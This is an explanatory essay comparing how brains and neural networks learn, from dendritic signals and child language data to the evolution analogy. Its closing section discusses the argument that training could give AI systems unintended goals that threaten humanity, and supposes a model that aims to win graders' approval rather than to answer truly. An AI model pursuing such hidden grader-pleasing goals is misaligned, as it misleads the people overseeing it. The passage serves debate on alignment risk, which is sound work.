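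Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, solved this by deciding for themselves what each neuron should do. The study appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, but the figures here are from the January 2025 preprint. In each of six mice, the researchers chose eight or ten neurons in layer 5 of the retrosplenial cortex, an area near the back of the brain, and randomly divided them into two groups of four or five. A computer measured the neurons' activity through a microscope and used it to rotate a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group, called P+, turned the pattern towards a horizontal target, and activity in the other, P−, turned it away.

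The mouse had 28 seconds to bring the pattern to the target and earn a drop of sugar water. The researchers set the difficulty so that chance activity would succeed about half the time. The mice succeeded in 63% of trials over the first eight days and 80% over the next six. They improved mainly by making the P− neurons less active, while the P+ neurons stayed about as active as before.

The researchers recorded each neuron at two heights, close to the cell body and far up the apical dendrite. Activity at the two points usually rose and fell together, so they fitted a line to all of a neuron's events to predict the size of the dendrite's response from the size of the cell body's. If the line predicted 5, a dendrite response of 6 gave a leftover of +1, which suggested extra input to the dendrite, while a response of 4 gave a leftover of −1.

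A broadcast signal should shift the leftovers of both groups in the same direction. Signals suited to each neuron's role should shift them in opposite directions, and the researchers found this pattern in all six mice. The averages, in standard deviations, were:

| | P+ neurons | P− neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern moving towards the target | 0.005 | −0.14 |
| Pattern moving away from the target | −0.10 | 0.05 |

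The differences are small, but they remained when the researchers looked only at neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both situations. A computer could also use the leftovers to tell successful trials from failures somewhat better than guessing, which would be right about 50% of the time. It was right 57% of the time using the two seconds before a trial ended, and 63% of the time using the two seconds afterwards.

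To test whether mice need these signals to learn, the researchers used light to activate inhibitory neurons that act on the apical dendrites. The difference between P+ and P− disappeared, and the mice did not learn the task. Even in the last six days, they succeeded in only 56% of trials, which was not reliably better than chance.

This is strong evidence that learning the task depends on what happens in or around the dendrites. But the intervention was not very selective, because it also reduced the frequency of events recorded near the cell bodies by almost four-fifths. The researchers adjusted the difficulty to suit the lower activity, so the task did not become harder. Still, neurons that are mostly silent may learn badly for reasons other than a missing teaching signal.

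In *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn* (MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, 2026), Harnett called the result "the first biological evidence" of neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex. The two groups' opposite responses support that claim, because a single broadcast signal could not easily produce them, but they don't show that the brain computes the signals by backpropagation.

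One reason, which Francioni and colleagues give themselves, is that the signals followed changes in the error, whereas classical backpropagation sends back the error itself. If the pattern moves from 60 degrees away from the target to 45, the error is still large, but the dendrites reflect its fall. If the pattern stays at 60 degrees, the error is large but there is no change for the dendrites to reflect.

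The researchers also leave open whether the signals cause synapses to change. They measured the activity of neurons but did not measure the strength of synapses, and the dendritic signals may help to control behaviour from moment to moment instead of causing lasting changes in the neuron. They also don't know whether the signals come from higher areas, from dopamine or similar chemicals, or from neighbouring cells. Backpropagation requires errors to pass from one layer to the previous layer, but the experiment examined neurons in only one layer.

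The experiment also could not test whether the signals were the right size, only whether they had the right sign. Backpropagation should send a neuron a correction twice as large if that neuron has twice as much influence on the result, but within each group every neuron had the same direct influence on the pattern. Neurons with no direct influence showed the same opposite responses if their activity tended to follow that of the P+ or P− group. They may have affected the result through their connections with those neurons. But the signals may also depend on which neurons are active together, which would be a less precise form of credit assignment than backpropagation.

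Other theories also predict role-specific signals. In target learning, feedback pushes neurons towards a desired pattern of activity, and they learn to reach it with less feedback, much as in prospective configuration. de Haan, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2025) argue for this theory in *Target learning rather than backpropagation explains learning in the mammalian neocortex*. *Hierarchical Target Learning in the Mammalian Neocortex* also reports that data from pyramidal neurons fit target learning and cannot easily be reinterpreted as backpropagation. Francioni and colleagues accept that their results could fit a version of target learning.

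A neuron might also receive an error as a change in activity over time. When the hidden unit in the predictive coding example moved from 0.5 to 0.9, the change of 0.4 equaled its error, so a synapse that responded to the change would not need a separate error signal. Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* that such differences in activity can closely approximate the gradients of backpropagation. But in June 2026 they still called it a major outstanding question whether the neocortex, the part of the cortex that these theories mostly concern, uses backpropagation.

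## How much more experience do networks need than people?

People seem to learn from far less experience than networks do. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. A child hears roughly 100 million words by age 13, or about one word for every 150,000 tokens in Llama 3's training data.

Both figures are approximate. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, which brings the ratio down to about 110,000. Estimates of how many words children hear also vary. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) puts the total at about 50 million by the age of five, and at that rate a child would reach 100 million at ten. These corrections are small compared with a factor of 100,000. A more serious problem is that both learners also receive input other than words.

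### What a count of words leaves out

Children also see, touch and move. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has compared what a child sees with a language model's training text by counting bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, which makes about 115 trillion bytes. Llama 3's training text, at about four bytes per token, comes to about 60 trillion bytes, so by this measure the child has had more data than the network.

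Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 120 million bytes, nearly all of them repeating what came before, while a 3,000-byte page of text may contain several new facts. Children who are born blind also learn to talk, so learning language doesn't require large amounts of visual data.

Children can also try out what they have learned. A toddler who asks for milk and gets juice finds out at once that something went wrong, whereas a network in pretraining cannot try out words on a listener.

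Word counts can also understate how much experience networks need, because developers often train a network on the same text several times. A network that goes through 100 million words ten times has processed a billion words. Children may also go over past experience, for instance in their sleep, but nobody knows how often.

Finally, the ratio compares how much experience the learners had, not how much they needed. Meta wanted models that could write programs and answer questions about law and medicine, which few 13-year-olds can do. To find out how much data a network needs for one skill, researchers have to limit its training data and then test that skill.

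### Grammar from a child's share of words

Much of this research tests grammar because of an argument in linguistics called the poverty of the stimulus. In the 1960s Noam Chomsky pointed out that the sentences a child hears are consistent with many grammars, yet children reliably arrive at the right one. He concluded that children are born with constraints specific to language, called Universal Grammar, which rule out the others.

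Questions are a standard example. A child who hears "The dog is hungry" and "Is the dog hungry?" could infer that English speakers form questions by moving either the first "is" or the "is" of the main clause to the front. Both rules work for this sentence, but they give different results for "The dog that is barking is hungry." The first rule produces "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", and the second produces the correct "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" Children learn the second rule, although they rarely hear questions that show which rule is correct.

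Researchers can test the argument with a neural network because it starts without any rules of grammar. If it learned the right rule from as many words as a child hears, Chomsky's conclusion would lose much of its support. Since 2023, researchers have competed each year in the BabyLM challenge to train the best language model they can on 10 million or 100 million words. The organisers supply 100 million words of text, of which about 28 million come from conversations with children and most of the rest from children's stories, film subtitles and a simplified version of Wikipedia (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). Competitors may use other text instead.

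The most common test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". A network scores a point when it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would earn 50%. An individual person scores close to 90%. Bazin and colleagues collected the scores of several networks:

| Network | Trained on 10 million words | Trained on 100 million words |
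|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, on BabyLM text | 66% | 75% |
| MiniBERTa, on Wikipedia and books | 73% | 80% |
| ELC-BERT, winner in 2023 | 80% | 85% |

The best score was 86%, from the 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, which was trained on 100 million words. On this test, then, a network trained on about as many words as a child hears comes fairly close to a person. However, the BERT networks' training method works better than GPT-2's but is less lifelike. They learn to fill in gaps using the words on both sides, whereas GPT-2 uses only the words that came before, as a listener does.

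The two winners in 2025 adapted GPT-BERT but scored only 71% with 10 million words and 77% with 100 million. The organisers had since limited competitors to about ten passes through the text, because they had noticed that entries with more computation did better, so the lower scores don't show that the designs had got worse. In the 2025 round, arranging the text by hand from simple to complex did not reliably help, but letting the network's own predictions guide what it trained on often did. Gul and colleagues add that no entry trained with images as well as text beat the organisers' baseline models. Entries that learned by interacting with another model did no better than the ordinary ones. For 2026 the organisers added a track that combines English, Dutch and Chinese, with results due at a workshop in Budapest in late October.

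The networks do much worse on the constructions that the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is about. Bazin and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained two networks on almost 10 million words of conversation with children, then tested them on questions like the one about the barking dog. Both networks mostly followed the wrong rule. One followed the correct rule in 26% of cases and the other in 15%.

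Text that resembles a child's experience did not consistently help either. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored 61% on BLiMP whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. On another benchmark, PoSH-Bench, which concentrates on the disputed constructions, the source of the text mattered more:

| Words of training text | Child-oriented mixture | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
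| 10 million | 65% | 49% |
| 30 million | 64% | 58% |
| 50 million | 69% | 57% |

Bazin and colleagues call the overall effect mixed. That is fair, although the child-oriented mixture did better on PoSH-Bench at every size. At most 40% of that mixture was speech directed at children, so something else in it may have caused the better results.

They also argue that if networks learned as children do, more childlike training data should change their results, so the lack of a clear effect suggests that the two learn differently. This inference is weaker than the test scores because Wikipedia and family conversation both contain plenty of ordinary grammar, and even a very childlike learner might do equally well with either.

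Bazin and colleagues are more convincing when they reply to researchers who claim that language models have refuted Chomsky. The models that handle grammar well were trained on far more words than any child encounters, and those trained on about as many words as a child encounters still fail on the crucial cases. These failures show only that the networks tested so far, with their particular biases, do not learn these rules from that much text. Bazin and colleagues add that this doesn't show that Universal Grammar exists.

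### Words from one child's life

BabyLM text comes from thousands of sources, and no child has heard that mixture. Other researchers have trained networks on the experience of a single child. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong, Wang and colleagues used 61 hours of video from a camera that an Australian boy, Sam, wore on his head at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of his waking hours and yielded 600,000 images and 37,500 utterances, according to MIT Technology Review's *This baby with a head camera helped teach an AI* (2024).

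The network turned each image and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training made the lists more alike if the image and utterance had occurred together and less alike if they hadn't. The pairings were often misleading, since parents talk about things the child isn't looking at. But if a parent says "ball" in twenty scenes and a ball is visible in twelve of them, while any other object appears in only two or three, the link between the word and the ball will gradually become the strongest. The network later picked the correct picture out of four for 62% of words, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Popular Science's *How a baby with a headcam taught AI to learn words* also reports the 62% figure.

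The result showed that a general-purpose network could learn to connect some words with things using very little data. But the words were simple nouns, and the researchers had transcribed the speech, so the network did not have to pick out words from a stream of sound.

A group at Princeton University has since recorded much more of children's lives. Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues (2026), in *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project*, describe putting cameras and microphones in 15 American homes and recording for 12 to 14 hours a day over a median of 944 days. Families could delete whatever they liked. Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, then trained a separate network on the speech around each of eight children, between 6 million and 27 million words per child. The study has since appeared in *Science*, according to Кузнецова–Фантони (2026), in *Нейросеть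 обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*, but the figures here are from the March 2026 preprint.

Each network has two main parts. An encoder assigns each 20 milliseconds of sound to one of 512 categories, which it learns from the audio. A decoder learns to predict the next category from the ones before, much as a language model predicts tokens. The network starts with no knowledge of English and trains on speech from the child's days in order. After each day, it also trains on a sample of past speech, mostly from recent days.

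The researchers tested each network every week on speech from the following week. They counted a word as learned once the network had confidently predicted its sounds at least 15 times. The network for a child they call Coral learned 38 of the 39 phonemes, the sounds that distinguish English words. It did not learn the sound in the middle of "measure", which was too rare in the recordings.

To measure vocabulary, the researchers asked caregivers every month which words on a standard list of 649 the child understood. Coral understood 97 at 12 months and, by the researchers' estimate, 632 at 24 months. The network's vocabulary grew at a similar pace and eventually included nearly the whole list. To compare all eight children with their networks, the researchers noted when each reached every 10% of the list, up to 90%. On average, child and network reached these points 22 days apart.

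Coral's network needed a large share of the speech in the home. With 10% of each day's speech, slightly less than an hour, it learned none of the 649 words by 24 months. With 30% it learned 80, and with 70% it learned about nine-tenths as many as it did with the full amount. Even with the same input as a child, the network had to go through that input many times. It learned little when it went through each day's speech only once or even five times, and did best with about 25 to 30 passes, beyond which more passes added little. Coral's home supplied roughly 10 million words a year, so the network processed 250 to 300 million words for each year of speech.

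The 22-day figure is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers fitted three settings to each child. One was the number of times the network updated its weights for each hour of speech. They chose it so that the network would have made about 100,000 updates by the age at which the child understood 50 words. Suppose that one child reaches this point after 1,000 hours of speech and another after 2,000, and that both networks make 25 passes:

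updates per hour for the faster child = 100,000 / (1,000 × 25) = 4

updates per hour for the slower child = 100,000 / (2,000 × 25) = 2

The slower child's network learns more slowly because the researchers made it that way. They also timed the decoder's learning by the age at which the child knew half the list and chose the number of passes that gave the best match.

Results that the researchers did not fit in this way are better evidence. The networks learned nouns in much the same order as the children, though this may be because both learned common words first. The networks were worse at matching how steeply each child's vocabulary grew, and tended to start late and then catch up.

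The measurements of the children have weaknesses too. Caregivers' reports of what a child understood stopped at 16 months, and the researchers extended the curves beyond that age. One caregiver's answers implied that a child understood more than 150 words at eight months, which Raviv and colleagues call exceptionally high.

The networks were trained on clearer speech than a child hears, which made their task easier. Home recordings are full of noise, echoes and people talking over each other, so the researchers had software transcribe the speech and read it out again in eight clear female voices. This also removed the natural rhythm and intonation that infants might use, which may have made the task harder. The networks had no visual input, so they learned only which sounds tend to follow one another and could not connect a word like "ball" to the object, as a child does. The study is good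 evidence that a general-purpose learner can find the sounds and words of English in ordinary household speech if it hears that speech often enough, but it did not test grammar or meaning.

Combining natural speech with natural vision has proved harder. DonanımHaber's *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil*, an article from a Turkish technology site, describes EgoBabyVLM, a 2026 challenge created by researchers at Meta, Stanford and other institutions. The challenge uses about 1,000 hours of video from cameras on young children's heads, roughly 16 times as much as Vong and colleagues had. Leading kinds of model fell short of expectations on this material, which is much messier than the captioned pictures they usually learn from. The article gives no scores, so it doesn't show how far short they fell. It also mentions a newer type of model, tested by Michael Frank's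 group at Stanford, that was better at learning how objects move and affect each other.

### Learning games by trial and error

Games allow a more exact comparison, because researchers can count every frame and move. In 2015 the company DeepMind reported that a single network design had learned to play 49 Atari video games from the picture on the screen and the score. It trained on 200 million frames of each game, or about 38 days of continuous play. DeepMind compared its scores with those of a professional tester who had practised each game for about two hours. The network had more than 450 times as much practice but still did worse than the tester on many of the games.

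Six years later, a program called EfficientZero beat the human score on the median game in a set of 26, after the equivalent of about two hours of play on each. It learned to predict how the game would respond and used those predictions to plan, which let it learn much more from each frame. This took a lot of computation, but it almost closed the gap in practice time on these games, which had looked like a basic difference between networks and people.

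The human tester, however, had years of experience before the two hours began. Someone new to a game still knows that ladders are for climbing and that keys open doors. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Rachit Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple game so that its objects no longer looked familiar. People took about twice as long to finish the redrawn version, while a reinforcement learning program did about equally well on both. This suggests that much of people's speed came from what they already knew.

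ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests how quickly a player can learn an unfamiliar game. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the games. In the foundation's paper on the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among leading AI models, at 0.5%. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to the foundation's results page for that model.

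A score on ARC-AGI-3 also depends on the harness, the software that shows the model the game, carries out its moves and manages the record of what has happened. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with its Standard harness, which is not tailored to any developer, and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing a long record. The foundation treats 62.7% as the score to compare with other models' scores.

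The 37-point difference came without any change to the model's weights. Much of the remaining difficulty was apparently in keeping track of what the model had already tried, which a person does without special software. Astra learned during the game through in-context learning, which depends on an enormous amount of earlier training. The score does not count that training, just as the tester's two hours of Atari did not count what the tester had learned growing up. In games of this kind, the best models can now learn something new from about as few attempts as people need, but they needed much more experience than people to get to that point.

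### Possible reasons for the gap

One explanation is that a child's experience is richer than text. Sam's recordings partly support this, since seeing the ball allowed the network to connect it with the word. But the BabyLM entries with images failed to beat the baselines, and the models in EgoBabyVLM did poorly on the sort of video that should have helped. Richer input may well help a child, but current networks don't seem able to take full advantage of it.

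Networks may need more experience than people partly because they miss social cues. Suppose a toddler hears a new word with 20 objects in view, and each wrong object has an even chance of being there each time someone says the word again. On average, about 10 of the 19 wrong candidates remain after the next scene, about 5 after the one following, and fewer than one after three more. If the parent points or looks at the right object, one scene may be enough. A network trained on separate images and sentences cannot easily use a glance this way.

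How much children depend on such help is less clear. Bazin and colleagues cite studies in which speech addressed to children contributed a good deal to learning English, while overheard speech contributed little. They also cite research on the Tsimane, a farming and foraging people in Bolivia, whose children learn to talk even though they hear very little speech addressed to them. Attention from adults may speed up learning without being essential to it.

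Choosing what to learn from can also greatly reduce the experience a learner needs. Imagine a dial with 1,000 settings and a light that comes on above a certain point. A learner who chooses each setting can halve the possibilities every time and find the point in about ten tries. A learner who watches someone else turn the dial at random would need about 1,500 turns on average to see the two settings on either side of it. Real tasks rarely let a learner halve the possibilities with every try. *Scientists made robots curious like toddlers, and it helped them learn language* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that a simulated robot learned language twice as fast when researchers at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology made it curious. A twofold gain is useful but small compared with a ratio of 100,000.

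Training algorithms are a stronger candidate for explaining the gap. EfficientZero needed less than 1% of the practice that DeepMind's first Atari player had, on the same sort of games and with no social help. When each was trained on 100 million words, GPT-BERT scored 11 percentage points higher than GPT-2 on BLiMP. Coral's network had to go over its experience 25 times or more, which suggests that each weight update extracted only a little of what the speech contained. Algorithms have improved enough in a few years that we can't assume today's ratio is a fixed property of networks.

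Inborn structure is the hardest explanation to test, because nobody can observe a child without it. Technology Networks' *Babies Can Categorize Objects in Their Brains Earlier Than Previously Thought* reports that researchers at Trinity College Dublin scanned the brains of 130 two-month-old babies as they looked at pictures. The babies' brain activity already differed between categories such as cats, birds and trees. This could mean some of the structure is there from birth, but a two-month-old has also been awake for several hundred hours and may have quickly learned to see.

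Babies' inborn structure might be a tendency to attend to faces and voices, or to group sounds and objects in useful ways, rather than knowledge of grammar. Either tendency would make later learning more efficient. The networks have some structure of this sort too. The Princeton researchers, for example, arranged for the encoder to stabilize before the decoder did most of its learning. If evolution shaped equivalent arrangements in children, counting a child's experience from birth leaves out part of what prepared the child to learn.

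## Is training more like evolution or like a lifetime of learning?

A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, whereas a network usually starts training with random weights. Comparing pretraining with childhood leaves evolution out, and some researchers think evolution is the better match. The two comparisons line up the stages differently:

| Stage of a language model | If pretraining is like childhood | If pretraining is like evolution |
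|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Growing up | The evolution of the species |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Schooling and practice | More evolution, or the start of a lifetime |
| Use, with fixed weights | Adult life | A lifetime of learning |

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman supports the comparison to evolution by pointing out that a network has separate phases for training and use, while people seem to have no such division. Patel adds that pretraining produces a model's ability to adapt to its current input, much as evolution produced the human ability to learn.

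The choice of analogy affects how one interprets the gap in experience between networks and children. The network is a very slow learner if pretraining is like a childhood, but if pretraining is like evolution, the network covers in a few months what took animals an immense number of lifetimes. The choice also affects predictions about what goals AI systems will have, since one well-known forecast relies on the comparison with evolution.

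### A genome too small to list a brain

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that most animal behaviour is inborn. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. Young mice raised by a mother of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents, so they can't have learned the design from her.

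Inborn behaviour has the advantage of working from birth. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while a competitor starts at 50% and needs a month of learning to reach the same level. More of the first species will survive that month. Learning is worth the delay when an animal needs knowledge that its genes can't supply. A fruit-eating animal might have an inborn tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local ones are.

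If behaviour is inborn, the genome must somehow specify the brain circuits that produce it. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, the letters of DNA. Each is one of four kinds, so it can hold 2 bits:

3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits = 775 megabytes

Zador puts the brain at about 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, or 100 trillion synapses in all. Listing a synapse means naming the neuron it connects to, and picking out one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits:

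100 trillion × 37 bits = 3,700 trillion bits, or about 460 terabytes

A list of every synapse in the human brain would be about 600,000 times too big for the genome, even if the genome stored nothing else and the list left out the strength of each synapse. A list for a small enough brain would fit. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so its full list would take about 7 kilobytes. Worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

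A mammal's genome must therefore contain rules for growing connections. A rule such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" would be enough to wire a brain of any size. Real brains may use more elaborate rules of this kind, since neuroscientists have long suspected that the cortex consists of many copies of one basic circuit.

The arithmetic rules out a complete list, but it doesn't show how much behaviour is inborn. It could even be evidence against inborn behaviour, because any detail the rules leave open has to come from experience or chance. The evidence for inborn behaviour comes from animals like the colt and the deer mice, and Zador acknowledges that humans are an outlier, with perhaps the longest learning period of any animal.

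In many of his examples, innate structure and learning work together. Young rats have neurons called place cells, each of which becomes active in a particular spot. These cells form a map the first time a rat explores outside the nest, so the tendency to make maps is inborn. The contents of each map, though, depend on where the rat goes. Monkeys raised without seeing a face prefer faces when they first see them, but still have to learn which face belongs to whom.

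Training a network has to do the jobs of both evolution and lifetime learning. Zador suggests that calling it "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate, or as inaccurate, as calling it "supervised learning".

The size of the genome also limits how far evolution can explain why children learn language from so little of it. Llama 3's training text came to about 60 trillion bytes, roughly 77,000 times the capacity of the genome. Children can inherit an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some generalisations over others before seeing the data, but the genome is too small to hold anything like a store of sentences.

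### What structure can do before training

Convolutional networks, a common design for recognising images, show how much a short wiring rule can specify. In a fully connected layer, every unit has its own weight for every pixel. An image of 100 by 100 pixels and a layer with as many units need 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million weights. In a convolutional layer, each unit receives only a small patch of the image, say 3 by 3 pixels, and all the units share the same nine weights, so nine numbers set about 90,000 connections. The rule works because an edge looks much the same wherever it appears.

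Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner of Johns Hopkins University tested what such structure can do without training. Their study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, SciTechDaily reports. They built dozens of untrained networks of three designs and gave them pictures of objects, people and animals. They compared the networks' activity with brain activity in people and other primates who had seen the same pictures.

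Adding many more units made little difference to fully connected networks or to transformers, the design behind most language models. But similar changes to the convolutional networks made their activity more like the brain's, until the resemblance rivalled that of conventional networks trained on millions or billions of images. Bonner argued that changes in design alone could not have produced this result if huge amounts of training data were the crucial factor.

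That is a fair conclusion about the similarity he measured, but an untrained network with brain-like activity still can't identify a cat in a picture. These comparisons also usually involve fitting a formula that predicts brain activity from the network's activity, so the similarity score may depend on some learning from brain data. And engineers based convolution partly on neuroscientists' findings about the visual cortex, so it is less surprising that convolutional networks resemble it.

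Even so, the experiment shows that structure alone can account for some of the resemblance people had credited to training. It also makes it a little more plausible that the category differences in the Dublin babies' brain scans needed very little learning. The experiment provides no similar evidence about language, and the design that most language models use gained little from the changes.

### Sutton's squirrel and Karpathy's zebra

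Richard Sutton thinks developers of language models are starting in the wrong place. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), he argued that imitation is not one of the basic ways animals learn. Babies wave their hands and move their eyes without being given examples of which muscles to use. A baby may want to make the same sound as its mother, but it has to discover how. Squirrels learn about the world without going to school, and Sutton thinks anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

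Patel replied with an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting a seal in the Arctic involves many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat safely, and nobody could work them all out alone. Young hunters have to copy their elders and then make small improvements. Sutton accepted this, but he called it a small addition to prediction and trial and error, which people share with other animals.

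Sutton's argument is more convincing for movement than for knowledge. A young hunter has no examples of the muscle commands needed to throw a harpoon, but does have examples of when and where to throw it. Language models learn mostly from examples of the second kind.

Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, agreed with Sutton that animals don't learn by having the right actions supplied to them. The closest example he could think of was an adult holding a child's hand around a spoon. But he denied that animals start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it wouldn't manage if it began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained policy would. Karpathy thinks that much of what looks like learning in young animals is the brain maturing, and that most of the rest adjusts abilities they already have.

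Developers also need a useful starting point for billions of weights. They can't rerun evolution to get one, but they can train on an enormous amount of text. "Pretraining is our crappy evolution," Karpathy wrote, meaning that it brings a network to the point where reinforcement learning can begin to work.

AlphaZero managed without such a start. It learned Go without any human games and beat AlphaGo, which had started from them. Karpathy replied that Go is a simple, closed world, essentially a harder version of noughts and crosses. This distinction is reasonable, since a program that plays itself always has some wins to learn from, whereas random typing will almost never produce working software.

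Patel pointed out a weakness in Karpathy's comparison when he interviewed him the following month. He said that evolution supplies a way of finding knowledge, while pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy answered that pretraining fills the network with facts but also builds general procedures for solving problems and adapting to new input, and that only the second resembles what evolution does for an animal. He suspects that the facts hold models back by leading them to rely on memory, and he would like researchers to find a way to remove many of them while keeping what he calls a "cognitive core". The procedures may turn out to be hard to separate from the facts.

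Karpathy calls the resulting systems ghosts, because they come from imitating human documents instead of from evolving to survive. He thinks that further training could make them more like animals, but that they might also remain as different from animals as planes are from birds. Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab, a company that aims instead to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

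### Where both comparisons break

Training differs from childhood in three ways. A child is born with some wiring already in place, whereas a network starts with random weights. A child can also try things out, which a network in pretraining cannot do. Finally, a child goes on learning as an adult, whereas a network's weights are usually fixed after training.

Training differs from evolution in that it passes on far more information. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, about 180 times as much as the human genome can hold, and every copy of the model includes all of it. A pretrained network can therefore contain the fact that Paris is the capital of France before anyone uses it, while no baby inherits such a fact. Zador thinks the genome's limited capacity may be useful, because only fairly general rules can fit in it, and general rules are more likely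 to suit new situations.

Training and evolution also use different information. Backpropagation calculates a separate correction for every weight. Natural selection relies only on the number of offspring each animal leaves, which depends on luck as well as genes. It can change a brain only by changing the rules for building it.

A conversation with a language model is not much like a lifetime of learning either, because whatever the model picks up disappears with the context unless someone stores it.

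Both comparisons also leave out culture. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, roughly calculates how much this matters. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years. Most animals pass on only their genes, so all of that learning is lost when they die, but people also pass on some of what they learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. The calculation assumes that one update in a brain is worth one generation of genetic change. Nobody can check this, but the difference is so large that culture would still be faster even if the assumption were considerably wrong.

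Pretraining text is a record of this accumulated culture. A network gets it before it has done anything else, unlike a newborn or an evolving species. Children receive culture too, but only after they can see, move and recognise the people passing it on.

Developers could try to copy both evolution and lifetime learning. Dupoux and colleagues propose an outer process, modelled on evolution, that searches for good starting points, and an inner one in which each learner develops from its starting point through experience. But this takes a lot of computation. If each learner needs a million updates and the search tries 10,000 learners, the total is 10 billion updates. Pope argued in 2023 that developers get more ability for the same computation by training one large network directly.

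### Does evolution predict what AI systems will want?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on evolution in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. One step in the argument is that developers can't reliably choose what an AI system will want.

Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, yet few people want to leave as many copies of their genes as possible. They want things that used to lead to surviving children, such as sweet food and sex. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review by the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, lists ice cream, sucralose and contraception among the examples. Sucralose is perhaps the clearest, because a taste for sweetness led our ancestors to energy-rich food, but sucralose provides almost no energy. Someone who knew only that selection favoured survival and reproduction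 would have had trouble predicting that people would want it.

Yudkowsky and Soares think training an AI system carries the same risk. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the book's online supplement, they describe gradient descent and natural selection as processes that "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior", though they accept that the two also differ. If training selects only for behaviour, a model trained to be helpful could acquire some other want that happened to produce helpful answers during training but might lead to very different behaviour in new circumstances.

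Quintin Pope had replied to earlier versions of this argument in 2023, arguing mainly that natural selection never shaped human behaviour directly. It shaped genes, the genes shaped a brain that learns and finds certain things rewarding, and that brain then learned how to behave. More than a billion updates take place in a brain before selection has any further effect on the genes. If someone learns to use contraception, nothing in the process can correct that behaviour. Developers, by contrast, directly change the weights that produce a model's behaviour, and can do so whenever they see a problem.

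Pope also objects to describing modern people as a system trained in one environment and then used in another, because everyone alive today learned in the modern world. He compares our ancestors and us to two networks trained separately on different data, which nobody would expect to behave alike.

In a longer post, *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he adds that selection couldn't make our ancestors value genetic fitness for its own sake because they had no concept of it, whereas language models encounter descriptions of human values throughout their training. Selection also couldn't act against a liking for ice cream before ice cream existed, but developers can penalise a model for behaviour they don't want.

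These differences seriously weaken the analogy as evidence. Natural selection produced desires that don't match genetic fitness, but we can't infer from this how often gradient descent will produce desires that don't match a developer's intentions.

But Pope's picture of separate training runs is only partly right, because babies like sweet tastes from birth. Someone trying sucralose for the first time therefore brings an old reward system into a new environment. The mismatch here is between what selection favoured and what the brain finds rewarding. The closest parallel in AI is a developer choosing a reward that fails to capture what the developer wants, as when OpenAI rewarded a playful style and its model began mentioning goblins. The sucralose case is less like the possibility that worries Yudkowsky and Soares most, in which a network receives the right reward and still learns the wrong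 goal.

Direct control over the weights has limits too. Developers can penalise only behaviour that occurs in training and that they notice. They can't penalise a model for giving in to a temptation that first appears after training, just as evolution couldn't select against overeating ice cream before ice cream existed. Different aims can also produce the same behaviour throughout training. Suppose one model aims to give true answers and another aims to give answers that its graders will accept. If the graders are always right during training, both models earn the same reward, so the reward gives no reason to prefer the first. We need experiments on networks to find out whether they learn the wrong aim in such cases, because we can't tell from human evolution.

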